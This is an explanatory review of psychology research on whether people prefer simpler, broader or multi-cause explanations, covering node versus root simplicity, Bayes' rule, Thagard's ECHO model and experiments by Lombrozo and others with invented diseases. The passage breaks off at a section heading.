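# What people prefer in explanations: simplicity, generality and the number of causes cited

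## The basic terms: causes, simplicity, generality and probability

An explanation of an event gives a reason why it happened, usually by naming one or more causes. Several explanations often fit the known facts equally well, but people still find some better than others. An explanatory virtue is a feature, such as simplicity or breadth, that philosophers or psychologists think makes an explanation better. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments to find out which of these virtues ordinary people respond to, and whether responding to them helps or misleads people.

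Many of the experiments use a choice like one that Pacer and Lombrozo describe in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. Chris is extremely tired and has been losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms. Insomnia and a poor appetite would also explain them, with the insomnia causing the tiredness and the poor appetite causing the weight loss. The symptoms are the facts to be explained, and the doctor can choose between an explanation with one cause and an explanation with two. When Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, gave students a choice of this form about invented alien diseases, nearly all of them chose the single disease.

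The same preference matters when a computer makes the diagnosis. In *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) point out that an AI system may diagnose a disease accurately while the people relying on it cannot tell how it reached the diagnosis. They add that work on explaining AI decisions had, at the time, made almost no use of what psychologists know about good explanations. A patient or a loan applicant usually sees the explanation but cannot inspect the system behind it. If people prefer explanations with few causes regardless of the facts, a company that chooses the explanations its users rate highest may give them explanations that omit much of what drove the decision.

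Researchers draw these cases as diagrams in which each possible cause or effect is a circle, called a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to every effect it can produce. In Chris's diagram, two arrows leave chronic fatigue syndrome, one for each symptom, while insomnia and poor appetite have one arrow each. The arrows represent general knowledge about causes. An explanation of Chris's case identifies which of the possible causes are present and normally leaves the rest open. For example, "Chris has chronic fatigue syndrome" does not rule out insomnia as well. Lombrozo used this reading to calculate the probabilities in her experiments.

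### What "simple" can mean

The best-known appeal to simplicity is Ockham's razor, the maxim against multiplying entities beyond necessity. Philosophers usually apply it to kinds of thing. A theory on which everything is physical is simpler in this sense than one with both physical and mental substances, however many objects each contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls this parsimony and distinguishes it from elegance, which concerns how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are. Parsimony and elegance can conflict. Astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone could observe it directly, which added a planet to the solar system but let them explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

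Chris's doctor has no such decision to make, because medicine already recognises all three conditions. The doctor only has to work out which of them Chris has, so the relevant number is how many causes are in the explanation of this one case. Pacer and Lombrozo distinguish two ways to count them. Node simplicity is the total number of causes that an explanation cites as present, and root simplicity is the number that it leaves unexplained. On both measures, a lower number means a simpler explanation.

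The two counts agree for Chris, at one cause against two, but they can differ when the causes have causes of their own. Pacer and Lombrozo give the case of Billy, who has much the same complaints but definitely does not have chronic fatigue syndrome. Depression may have caused both his insomnia and his loss of appetite, or he may not be depressed and the two may have arisen independently. The explanation with depression cites three causes and leaves only the depression unexplained, while the one without it cites two and leaves both unexplained. Node simplicity therefore favours the explanation without depression and root simplicity favours the one with it, so the statement "people prefer simple explanations" does not by itself predict which one people will prefer.

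An explanation's length in words is separate from the number of causes it cites. An explanation that describes how one cause works can be longer than one that lists five causes, so a person can consistently prefer explanations that are long and cite few causes. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, a review of the field up to 2016, Lombrozo cites experiments in which adults preferred longer explanations, and suggests that people may treat length as a sign of information.

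### What "general" can mean

Generality is just as ambiguous. Its most familiar form is breadth, the number of observed facts an explanation accounts for. Insomnia alone accounts for Chris's tiredness but not his weight loss, so it has less breadth than chronic fatigue syndrome. Counting facts works in an example this small, but Lombrozo notes in a review that it is much less clear how to assess an explanation that predicts more observations less precisely, or one that accounts for fewer facts of more varied kinds. Most experiments avoid such cases.

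An explanation may also predict effects that nobody has yet checked. Lombrozo's review gives the example of a patient who has one of two invented diseases. Vellereum always produces abnormal levels of alanine in the blood, and Pythium always produces abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. The patient's alanine is abnormal and the valine result has not come back. Both diseases account for the one observed fact, so they have equal breadth, but Pythium also predicts abnormal valine. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) call the number of unobserved effects an explanation can account for its latent scope. They report that people favour explanations with less latent scope, though other researchers dispute the strength of this result.

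A causal relation can also be general in that it keeps holding when background conditions change, which is called stability. For example, a drug that lowers fever in children and adults, with or without food, has a more stable effect than one that works only in adults who have just eaten. But when the only fact to explain is one adult's recovery after lunch, the two explanations have equal breadth, because either drug would account for it.

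Finally, an explanation can be general because it is worded abstractly. The description "has a sleep disorder" is true of more people than "has insomnia" but is less informative about each of them. Saying that Chris has a sleep disorder instead of insomnia changes neither the number of causes nor the number of symptoms covered, so the weight loss is still unexplained.

### Bayes' rule

None of these features settles which explanation is more probable. The standard tool for that is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use here in its odds form:

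posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With A and B for two competing explanations and E for the observed facts, the same rule in symbols is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The upright bar means "given", so P(A | E) is the probability that explanation A is true given the facts E. The posterior odds on the left, which a doctor wants to know, compare the two explanations after taking the facts into account.

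The prior odds compare the explanations before anyone considers the symptoms. The prior probability of a disease is its base rate, meaning how common it is in the population. If two diseases occur independently, the prior probability of having both is the product of their base rates. Multiplying two small fractions gives a much smaller one, which is the main reason a single cause so often has the higher prior probability. But two diseases can have the higher prior probability if both are common enough. In one version of Lombrozo's task, 50 members of a population of 750 have the disease that produces both symptoms, while 225 and 210 have the diseases that produce one each. The single disease has a prior probability of 50/750, or about 0.067, and the pair has 0.30 × 0.28, or 0.084. The prior odds are about 4 to 5, slightly against the explanation with fewer causes.

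The likelihood ratio compares how well the explanations fit the facts. A likelihood is the probability of the facts if the explanation is true. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) illustrates this with a patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache. Colds are common, so a cold has a high prior probability, but few people with a cold also have a stomach ache. Few people have allergies and a stomach virus at once, but most of those who do would have these symptoms. The combination therefore has a lower prior probability than the cold but a higher likelihood. In everyday English, by contrast, a person who calls an explanation "likely" nearly always means that its posterior probability is high.

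Another example from the same paper gives numbers for both parts. A plane has crashed, either because its landing system failed or because its wings and its engine both failed. Suppose each kind of failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent. The prior odds are then 1/1,000 against 1/1,000,000, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of the landing system. If either explanation would make a crash certain, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds stay at 1,000 to 1. Now suppose that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash, and that the probability of both the smoke and the crash is 1 in 10,000 if the landing system failed and 1 if the wings and engine failed. The posterior odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10. The explanation with two causes is now ten times as probable as the other, although it is no simpler than before.

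Experimenters can use the rule as a benchmark. They give people the base rates, calculate the posterior odds, and check whether people favour the single cause more than those odds warrant. If people do, this comparison alone is not enough to tell why. They may have used their own prior probabilities or combined the numbers incorrectly. They may also like the explanation for a reason unrelated to its probability, such as its being easier to remember.

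### How researchers measure preference

Researchers commonly use three methods to ask people which explanation they prefer. In a forced choice, people pick one option from a list. On a rating scale, they score each explanation, often from 0 to 100, or mark a point on a line between two explanations. In a free response, they write whatever they like, and the researchers sort the answers afterwards.

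These methods do not measure exactly the same thing. A forced choice counts how many people prefer each explanation, not how strongly they prefer it, so a slight leaning that everybody shares can produce a vote of nearly 100%. It can also make people appear to have a preference when they have none. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, asked people about an invented tribe, half of them hunters and half spear fishermen. Both groups carry spears, and the fishermen also carry nets. If you meet a man with a spear and do not know whether he has a net, he is equally likely to be either. When participants had to pick one, 80% chose "hunter", the explanation with the smaller latent scope. When other participants answered on a scale whose midpoint meant "both equally likely", only 24% leaned towards "hunter" and 74% chose the midpoint. Many people in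 the forced choice evidently also knew that the chances were even, since about a third of them wrote this when given space to comment.

Free responses let people write "can't tell". In *The latent scope bias*, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) collected free responses about patients with some confirmed symptoms and some unconfirmed ones. About a third of the answers were noncommittal, but a majority still named the disease with the smaller latent scope. The researchers also defend forced choices, arguing that people often face them in life. For example, a doctor who thinks two diseases are equally probable may still have to treat one first.

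The wording of the question matters too. Lombrozo asked for the "most satisfying" explanation to make clear that she wanted a personal judgement, and avoided "most likely" because she didn't want to tell participants which standard to apply. But "satisfying" has more than one meaning. Stephan suggests that some people may think the question is about which outcome would be better for the patient, in which case they would choose a disease with fewer symptoms for reasons unrelated to explanation.

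*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) directly compared questions about satisfaction with questions about probability, using 100-point scales and a choice between one disease and two. In the first study, participants had to estimate the prior probabilities and likelihoods. After statistical adjustment for those estimates, the single disease had an advantage of about 28 points on both questions. In the second study, participants were given the numbers, and the advantage fell to about 13 points for probability but was still about 24 for satisfaction. The wording of the question therefore made a large difference when people knew the probabilities, but no detectable difference when they were unsure of them. This makes a high satisfaction rating weak evidence that a person also thinks the explanation is true.

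Results also depend on what else participants see. *An Empirical investigation of JointSeparate Effect on Preference of Causal Explanation*, by Shimojo, Miwa and Terai, reports that the number of causes affected judgements differently when people compared two explanations side by side and when they judged each one alone. In their 2020 experiments, the researchers told participants the prior probability of each explanation, including the joint probability where there were two causes, and asked how probable it was that the patient had the disease or diseases. The number of causes then had no significant effect. It had a small effect among other participants, who first read a short description of simplicity that did not suggest simpler explanations are better, though this effect was not statistically significant in one of the three versions of the experiment.

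## The case that people prefer fewer causes

Scientists have long been advised to cite few causes. In *Principia*, Newton told his readers to admit no more causes of natural things than are "both true and sufficient to explain their appearances", because he believed that "Nature is pleased with simplicity". According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, he called the advice a hypothesis in the first edition of 1687 and a rule from the second edition onwards.

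Psychologists who say that people prefer fewer causes think that when two explanations both fit the facts, people usually find the one with fewer causes better. This could be true even if nature is not simple. Lombrozo adds that people tend to think the explanation with fewer causes is more probable. On her account, they give it a higher prior probability, then adjust for the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They can still favor an explanation with more causes, but only with stronger evidence than the rule alone would require.

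### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

The early experiments tested a theory by the philosopher Paul Thagard. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) proposed that people accept a hypothesis when it fits their observations and other beliefs better than its competitors do. Thagard applied the theory to Lavoisier's argument for oxygen, Darwin's argument for evolution, and legal reasoning.

Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out the theory as seven principles. Two statements "cohere" when they hold together, and the relation is symmetric. A hypothesis coheres with each fact it explains and with any other hypothesis that helps to explain that fact. Analogous explanations of analogous facts also cohere. Statements that contradict each other "incohere". So do rival hypotheses about the same fact, unless an explanation connects them. Reports of observations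 have some acceptability of their own. Beyond that, a statement's acceptability depends on what it coheres with, and a hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a few of many relevant observations.

Thagard's theory favors breadth because a hypothesis that explains more facts coheres with more of them. Its principle about explanation also favors simplicity. If several hypotheses are needed together to explain a fact, their coherence with the fact and with each other falls in inverse proportion to their number. Thagard doesn't object in principle to explanations that draw on many assumptions, but he argues that scientists distrust a theory that needs many ad hoc ones.

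He also wrote a computer program, ECHO, that puts the principles to work. Each statement is a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Links with positive weights join statements that cohere, and links with negative weights join statements that conflict. At each step the program multiplies the activation of every neighbouring unit by the weight of its link and adds up the results to get a net input:

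net_j = Σ w_ij × a_i(t)

If the net input is positive, the unit moves towards 1:

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − θ) + net_j × (1 − a_j(t))

If net_j is negative, the last term becomes net_j × (a_j(t) + 1), which moves the unit's activation towards −1. The constant θ, which Thagard sets at 0.05, makes activation fade unless input sustains it.

Suppose Cheryl has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. She may be pregnant, which would explain all three symptoms. Or she may have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis (glandular fever) and picked up a stomach virus. The symptoms start with an activation of 1 and the hypotheses with an activation of 0. Thagard's standard weight for a positive link is 0.04. Pregnancy explains each symptom on its own, so its activation after one step is 3 × 0.04, or 0.12. If the programmer enters the other three conditions as a joint explanation of the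 symptoms, each link has only a third of the standard weight, and each condition reaches 3 × 0.04/3, or 0.04. Pregnancy therefore has three times the activation of any rival before the negative links between them take effect.

The calculation leaves out how common pregnancy and mononucleosis are. Van Overwalle, in *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction*, considers this kind of omission a serious fault. He points out that ECHO does not respond to how often a cause and its effect occur together, even with one cause and one effect, and does not learn from experience. If people judged explanations as ECHO does, they would keep choosing the single cause however rare it was.

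### Cheryl's symptoms and the problem of probability

Cheryl's story comes from an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993), which tested Thagard's principles on ordinary people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research for people who build AI systems, describes the design. Participants read short stories that each contained several events to explain, and rated how probable and how good the explanations were. For Cheryl's story, some groups judged a narrow explanation, such as mononucleosis, which accounts only for her tiredness, while others judged the broad one, pregnancy, or the conjunction of all three separate conditions.

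Participants rated pregnancy above the combination of causes, as the principle of simplicity predicts. They also preferred explanations that covered more of the events, as the principle of breadth predicts. Van Overwalle reports that Read and Marcus-Newhall found strong support for two further principles. People favoured explanations that were themselves explained, and the strength of an explanation depended on the available alternatives. ECHO could reproduce the ratings closely, but Van Overwalle's own simulations, which used a network that learns from examples, often matched them better.

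However, Lombrozo pointed out that participants may have preferred pregnancy as an explanation because it seemed more probable, rather than because it was simpler. They were not told how probable each condition was. If each of the four conditions had a probability of 1 in 10 and they were independent, the three separate conditions would occur together in 1 person in 1,000, and pregnancy would be 100 times as probable as that combination. Pregnancy could be far rarer than any of the other conditions and still be more probable than all three together. Participants who cared only about probability would therefore have given the same ratings as participants who cared about simplicity.

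For their test of breadth, Read and Marcus-Newhall asked participants to estimate the probability of each separate condition. Lombrozo multiplied the three estimates in each story and found that the product was always lower than the probability participants gave to the single cause. The explanation participants preferred was therefore also the more probable one by their own estimates.

Lagnado (1994), in a master's thesis at the University of Birmingham, tried to separate the effect of simplicity from that of probability. His participants chose whether to explain two symptoms by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that cause one each. He told them the probability of having the single disease and of having both of the others. Simplicity seemed to make no difference once participants knew these probabilities. Lombrozo reports that most preferred the single disease when it was more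 probable, found the explanations equally good when the probabilities were equal, and preferred the two diseases when those were more probable.

But all 20 participants were graduate students in computer science, and each saw three versions of the same problem in which only the probabilities changed. They could have guessed what the experimenter was interested in. Lagnado acknowledged that this prevented strong conclusions.

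### Lombrozo's four experiments

Lombrozo used invented diseases so that participants could not draw on medical knowledge. In her first two experiments, each person judged a single case. The 48 students in the first experiment read about Treda, an alien with purple spots and sore "minttels". In one condition, they learned that one disease always causes both symptoms and that two other diseases each cause one of them. They were not told how common the diseases were, and 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. In the other condition, either of two diseases could cause both symptoms. One affected 73 of 750 aliens and the other affected 50, and 92% chose the more common disease. So people respond to probability when the explanations are equally simple. When they have no probabilities, they respond to something that goes with having fewer causes.

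Their reasons show that the problem with Cheryl's case remained. Of those who chose the single disease, 17% mentioned simplicity and 39% said that one disease was enough to explain both symptoms. Another 39% said that the single disease was more likely, generally because an alien is more likely to have one disease than two. That is correct if all three diseases are about equally common and none affects more than half the population.

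In the second experiment, Lombrozo supplied the missing base rates. She divided 144 students into eight groups of 18 and gave each group a different set. The disease that causes both symptoms, D1, always affected 50 of the 750 aliens. She varied the frequencies of the other two diseases, D2 and D3, so that the odds ran from 15 to 1 in favour of the single disease to 10 to 1 against it. She did not state the odds, so participants had to work them out from the base rates.

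Overall, 71% chose the single disease. That share fell as the odds of a single disease fell, but more slowly than it should have. The table gives the groups for which Lombrozo reports exact figures, alongside those from her third experiment. The second column shows what would happen if people chose each explanation in proportion to its probability, a common pattern that psychologists call probability matching.

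| Odds, one disease against two | Share choosing one disease under probability matching | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 61% | not run |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

To measure the preference, Lombrozo fitted a logistic regression, which treats the log of the odds that a participant chooses the single disease as a straight line:

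log(choice odds) = constant + slope × log(probability odds)

With perfect probability matching, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. A slope well below 1 would mean that people gave the frequencies too little weight. Lombrozo found a slope of about 0.8, which did not differ significantly from 1. The constant was about 1.3 in favour of the single disease, clearly different from 0. Undoing the logarithm gives a multiplier of about 4, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. As a group, the students behaved as if they had used the frequencies correctly but had begun with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the single disease, a prior probability of about 79%.

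One of the eight groups shows what the multiplier does. Of 750 aliens, 50 have D1, 268 have D2 and 280 have D3:

P(D1) = 50/750 = 0.067

P(D2 and D3) = (268/750) × (280/750) = 0.357 × 0.373 = 0.133

About 50 aliens have the single disease and about 100 have the pair. Every disease always produces its symptoms, so the posterior odds of the single disease to the pair remain 1 to 2. Multiplying these odds by 4 gives 2 to 1 in favour of the single disease, or 67%, which is the share of students who chose it.

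The match is not always this close. At odds of 1 to 10, the same multiplier predicts that 29% would choose the single disease, but 39% did. Each group had 18 people, so one person's choice moves the result by more than five percentage points. The multiplier also describes the group and not necessarily any one member. At odds of 1 to 2, a mixture of students who always pick the more probable explanation, and so never choose the single disease, and students who care only about simplicity, and so always choose it, could produce the same percentage as a group in which everybody had the same moderate bias.

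Two simpler explanations of the result do not fit the data well. One is that the students could not multiply probabilities, but 69% solved a separate problem that required it, and they were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose the two diseases. The other is that the students misread the task. Some did think that a disease that does not cause a symptom prevents it, but when Lombrozo left out all 17 people who might have misunderstood, the estimated prior fell only from 79% to 76%.

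In the third experiment, 108 students saw the frequencies instead of reading them. For each disease, a computer showed them 75 aliens in batches, two seconds per batch. Aliens that tested positive had a sign such as a red dot on the forehead. Preferences were similar, with 63% choosing the single disease overall, but the estimated prior was lower, at 68%.

Lombrozo then asked the students to estimate what percentage of the population had each disease. The true figure for D1 was just under 7%. When the odds were 1 to 2 against the single disease, students who had chosen it gave an average estimate of 19%, and those who had chosen the pair gave 8%. At 1 to 10, the averages were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not significant by itself, but the effect was clear when the two conditions were combined. When the single disease was more probable than the pair, or nearly as probable, both kinds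 of student gave similar estimates. The choice of explanation did not affect estimates of D2 and D3, so the students who chose the single disease were not just bad at remembering frequencies. Lombrozo concluded that they had probably inflated their estimates of D1 because of their choice. She could not confirm this from her data, since everyone chose an explanation before estimating.

The fourth experiment showed a limit to the preference. At odds of 2 to 3, Lombrozo told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including that about 73 had both D2 and D3, against 50 with D1. Only 17% of this group chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the second experiment, where students at the same odds had to work out the figure of 73 themselves. Similarly, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai found that the number of causes had no significant effect on people who already knew the joint probabilities.

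Telling people the figure might have hinted that they should answer by probability. Lombrozo checked this by asking another group, who did not get the figure, to pick the "most likely" explanation, which hints at probability just as strongly. In this group 46% still chose the single disease, and those who did were more likely to have got the multiplication problem wrong. Some people, then, probably use the preference for fewer causes as a substitute for a calculation they cannot do. The preference should therefore matter most where nobody supplies joint probabilities, as is usual outside a laboratory.

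### Preschool children

If people rely on simplicity when they cannot work out the odds, young children should rely on it more than adults do. In *Occam's Rattle* (2012), Bonawitz and Lombrozo tested children aged from just under four to six, using a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip in the toy's bin turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip did both. The child helped count the chips into a container, and the experimenter poured them into a bag. She then knocked the bag towards the toy, pretending it was an accident, and the light and fan came on. She said that one or two chips might have fallen in, and asked what the child thought they were.

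The researchers varied the odds by changing the number of chips. In the 1:1 condition, the bag held one blue chip, three red and three green. They assumed that one chip or two chips were equally likely to fall. The blue chip's chance of falling was therefore the average of 1/7 and 2/7, which is 3/14. A red and a green chip could fall together only if two chips fell, so the chance of that was ½ × 3/7, also 3/14. The other conditions had more red and green chips, which made the odds 1:2, 1:4 and 1:6 against blue.

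In the 1:1 condition, eight of the 16 children said that a blue chip had fallen in, and only one said a red and a green chip. The other seven gave different answers, such as a blue and a red chip. More children named red and green as that pair became more probable, and in the 1:6 condition 10 of the 16 did. Five still said blue, although its probability was under 15%.

The 1:1 ratio favors the single-chip answer because it counts every case in which the blue chip fell, alone or with another. The probability that the blue chip fell alone is only 1/14, a third of the probability of a red and a green. A child who meant "a blue chip and nothing else" was therefore choosing the less probable explanation even in this condition. The same calculation may help to explain the adults' answers. Bonawitz and Lombrozo gave 64 adults the same task, and 52 answered red and green, including 10 of the 16 in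 the 1:1 condition. They found no sign that the adults preferred fewer causes, and suggest that adults could work out which answer was more probable and so didn't need to rely on simplicity.

A second experiment addressed the possibility that the children might have expected only one chip to fall, or matched the red and green chips to the toy's red bulb and green fan. This time the experimenter used yellow, purple and orange chips and a mechanical claw, after showing that the claw picked up one chip as often as two. With even odds, 10 of 20 children named the single chip and five named the pair. With odds of 1:6, six named the single chip and 13 the pair. Each child then did the task again with the other odds, but more than half repeated their first answer, so the researchers analysed only the first trial. They suggest that children's sensitivity to simplicity and probability may be "relatively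 fragile".

### Which causes people count

In all of these experiments, the explanation with fewer causes also left fewer causes unexplained. A participant who favoured one disease over two could therefore have preferred either fewer causes in total (node simplicity) or fewer unexplained causes (root simplicity). Pacer and Lombrozo designed two sets of diseases for which these measures rank the explanations differently.

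In the chain structure, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which always causes both of the patient's symptoms. An alien can also get Tritchet's without having Hummel's. In the diamond structure, Hummel's can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's disease, which together cause the symptoms. Here too, an alien can get Tritchet's and Morad's without having Hummel's.

Participants chose between two main explanations. In the complete explanation, the alien had Hummel's disease, which led to everything else. In the proximal explanation, the alien did not have Hummel's disease and had independently developed the disease or diseases that directly caused the symptoms.

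| Structure | Explanation | Causes present (node simplicity) | Causes left unexplained (root simplicity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Complete | 2 | 1 |
| Chain | Proximal | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond | Complete | 3 | 1 |
| Diamond | Proximal | 2 | 2 |

People who follow node simplicity would choose the proximal explanation in both structures, while people who follow root simplicity would have no preference in the chain and would choose the complete explanation in the diamond. In the first experiment, 44% chose the complete explanation in the chain and 83% chose it in the diamond, as root simplicity predicts.

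Pacer and Lombrozo's sample was small. They recruited 68 people online, but only 36 passed the checks that they had read and understood the instructions, which left 18 for each structure. The later experiments were larger but excluded similar proportions of people, so the results may hold only for people who read carefully or have good memories. The researchers had chosen the checks before collecting any data, and the main results were the same when they used looser checks that readmitted some of those excluded.

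Probability might also explain the result. Participants were given no frequencies, so they may have assumed that Tritchet's and Morad's diseases rarely occur together unless Hummel's disease has caused both. So in the second experiment, 291 people first saw pictures of 120 aliens, each marked to show which diseases it had. The ratio of cases fitting the proximal explanation to cases fitting the complete one ranged from 3:1 to 1:3 across groups.

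In the chain, people's choices followed these frequencies, with no sign of a preference for either explanation. In the diamond, people chose the complete explanation more often than the frequencies warranted. In one diamond group, 36 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's disease without Hummel's, and 18 had all three. Under probability matching, 33% of people would have chosen the complete explanation, but 69% did. Across all the diamond groups, the estimated prior in favour of the complete explanation was also 69%, close to the 68% that Lombrozo found when her students saw cases instead of reading numbers. The excess appeared only when the frequencies favoured the proximal explanation or were even.

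These participants had seen how often the diseases occurred together, and they still preferred fewer causes. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, giving participants a number had nearly removed the preference. The difference may be because people who see 12 screens of aliens, for three and a half seconds each, get only a rough idea of the frequencies.

People's comments on their choices suggest that root simplicity is less like simplicity in the ordinary sense. In the second experiment, only 25 people cited simplicity as a reason for their choice, and 22 of them were defending the proximal explanation, which cites fewer causes in total. So the few who mentioned simplicity mostly meant node simplicity, while the group as a whole chose in line with root simplicity. Pacer and Lombrozo accept that their measure may not be what people mean by the word, but they keep the name because the measure resembles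 ideas in philosophy and science, such as Einstein's aim of covering the most facts with the fewest axioms.

The wording of the options also limits what the result shows. The proximal explanation said that the alien did not have Hummel's disease. In ordinary conversation, people who cite only the nearest cause usually leave out the earlier causes without denying them. An explanation that doesn't mention Hummel's disease is true whether or not the alien has it, so it can never be less probable than the complete explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo did not offer that option, so people's dislike of the proximal explanation in the diamond is not evidence that they would dislike an explanation that only leaves out the earlier causes.

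### Memory after choosing a simple explanation

Pacer and Lombrozo also used the second experiment to re-examine the inflated estimates that Lombrozo had found. After choosing an explanation, participants estimated how many of the 120 aliens had had each combination of diseases. Pacer and Lombrozo subtracted the estimated number of cases fitting the proximal explanation from the estimated number fitting the complete one, then compared the result with the true difference. For example, if 18 aliens fitted the complete explanation and 36 fitted the proximal one, the true difference was −18. A participant who remembered these numbers as 25 and 30 would give a difference of −5, an error of 13 aliens in favour of the complete explanation. People who had chosen the complete explanation made larger errors in its favour than people who had not.

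This could mean that choosing an explanation distorts memory, or that people with distorted memories choose the explanation that fits those memories. The third experiment tested these possibilities by varying the order of the tasks. All 168 participants saw the diamond structure. Some chose an explanation before estimating the frequencies, and the rest estimated first. An unrelated question about why a woman was sneezing kept the delay equal for both groups.

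The order of choosing and estimating mattered when the frequencies did not support the complete explanation. When the frequencies were even, the gap in error between people who chose the complete explanation and people who chose the proximal one was about 27 aliens wider if they chose before estimating. When the frequencies favoured the proximal explanation 3:1, the gap was about 13 aliens wider. When they favoured the complete explanation 3:1, the order made no detectable difference. Because the experimenters controlled the order, this is much better evidence than Lombrozo's that the choice itself contributes to the distortion. People who choose a root-simpler explanation against the evidence may later remember the evidence as more favourable than it was, and so have less reason to reconsider.

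The fourth experiment, with 117 participants, tested whether the preference depends on how reliably the root cause produces its effects. The frequencies always favoured the proximal explanation by 36 cases to 18, but the number of aliens who had Hummel's disease without Tritchet's or Morad's varied. In the strong condition there was one such alien, so 18 of the 19 aliens with Hummel's disease (95%) also had the other two, compared with 36% of those without it. In the weak condition there were 21, so the figure was 46%, barely above the 44% among aliens without Hummel's disease.

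People chose the complete explanation more often when the link was stronger, but even in the weak condition 53% chose it, well above the 33% that probability matching would give. Someone who only counted unexplained causes would have had the same preference in every condition, because the complete explanation always left one cause unexplained and the proximal explanation always left two. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value an explanation with few root causes because a strong root cause is useful for predicting and changing what happens next.

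## The case that people prefer more causes and more mechanism

Every disease in Lombrozo's experiments always produced its symptoms, so a student who had named one disease that caused both symptoms had nothing left to explain. Most events are harder to explain. In *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction* (1994), Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon use the example of Kim, who had a traffic accident. Kim is near-sighted and tends not to wear her glasses while driving, and the road was very slick that night. On most nights she presumably gets home safely without her glasses, and most drivers cope with a slick road, so someone who hears only one of these causes can still reasonably ask why the accident happened.

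The case for more causes starts from the view that explaining an event requires naming the causes that mattered and showing how they led to it. On this view, one cause is enough only if it would have produced the event by itself. People who ask for a second cause, or for the steps between cause and event, are asking for something the first answer left out.

### Two reasons for one decision

Much of the early evidence comes from social psychologists who studied how people explain others' actions. Leddo, Abelson and Gross (1984) gave participants a story about John, who decided to go to Dartmouth College, and asked how likely various explanations were. Some explanations gave one reason, such as that John wanted to attend a prestigious college or that Dartmouth offered a good course in his subject. Others, called conjunctive explanations, joined two reasons with "and". Ahn and Nosek (1998),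 in *Heuristics Used in Reasoning with Multiple Causes and Effects*, report that participants rated the conjunctive explanations as more likely than those with one reason.

Taken literally, those ratings break a rule of probability. With C1 and C2 for the two reasons and E for John's decision:

P(C1 and C2 | E) = P(C1 | E) × P(C2 | C1 and E)

The last term is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1, and the left side cannot be more than P(C1 | E). Everyone who chose Dartmouth for both reasons also chose it for the first. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people mistakenly rate a combination as more probable than one of its parts.

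Some invented figures show how a sensible person could still give those ratings. Suppose Dartmouth offers places to 1,000 students, and 150 accept.

| What the student wants | Offered a place | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and the course | 100 | 60 |
| Prestige only | 200 | 40 |
| The course only | 100 | 20 |
| Neither | 600 | 30 |

Of the 150 students who accept, 100 want prestige (67%) and 60 want both things (40%), so the single reason is more probable, as the rule requires. But a participant might instead be judging how strongly the reasons would lead a student to accept, which in the terms of Bayes' rule means comparing likelihoods. Of the 300 students who want prestige, 100 accept (33%), while 60 of the 100 who want both accept (60%).

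A participant might also take "John wanted to attend a prestigious college" to mean that this was his only reason. Of the 150, 40 (27%) fit that description, fewer than the 60 who want both. Neither of these participants has made a mistake in probability, but they have interpreted the question differently from how the researchers meant it.

### Which question people answer

Leddo, Abelson and Gross rejected the possibility that participants were judging how likely the decision was, given the reasons. They argued that an extra reason should then always raise the rating, but participants had rated some conjunctive explanations below one of the single ones. Ahn and Nosek think they dismissed this possibility too quickly. Two reasons that don't form a coherent story may not make an event seem any more likely than one reason does, so a person could be judging likelihood and still give such a pair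 a low rating.

To test the idea, Ahn and Nosek wrote stories in which the same three events could be causes or effects. In one version, distant parents and poor health can each make a baby cry more than average. In the other, a baby's crying can make her parents distant and damage her health. Participants learned that a baby called Amy cries more than average. Depending on the version, they rated from 1 to 9 how likely it was that the other two events had caused this, or that it would cause them. They rated the two events both together and separately. The rule about conjunctions applies equally to both versions, but only the first requires people to reason backwards from effect to cause. Ahn and Nosek expected them to reason from cause to effect instead.

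In the first study, with 56 Yale students, 73% rated the pair of causes above the less likely single cause, while 43% made the corresponding mistake about the pair of effects. Each student saw both versions, which might have encouraged them to answer both in the same way. When 46 new participants saw only one version each, the figures were 92% and 32%. Ahn and Nosek also asked this second group the forward question, how likely Amy was to cry given one or both causes. Adding the second cause raised ratings by 1.7 points on the forward question and 1.5 points on the backward question. One would expect similar increases if people answered the backward question as though it were the forward one.

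The results also fit the other reading. "Amy cries because her parents are distant" can suggest that this is the only reason, whereas "her crying will make her parents distant" doesn't suggest that this is the only effect. Neither reading explains why a third of participants still made the mistake about effects.

### Causes that fit together

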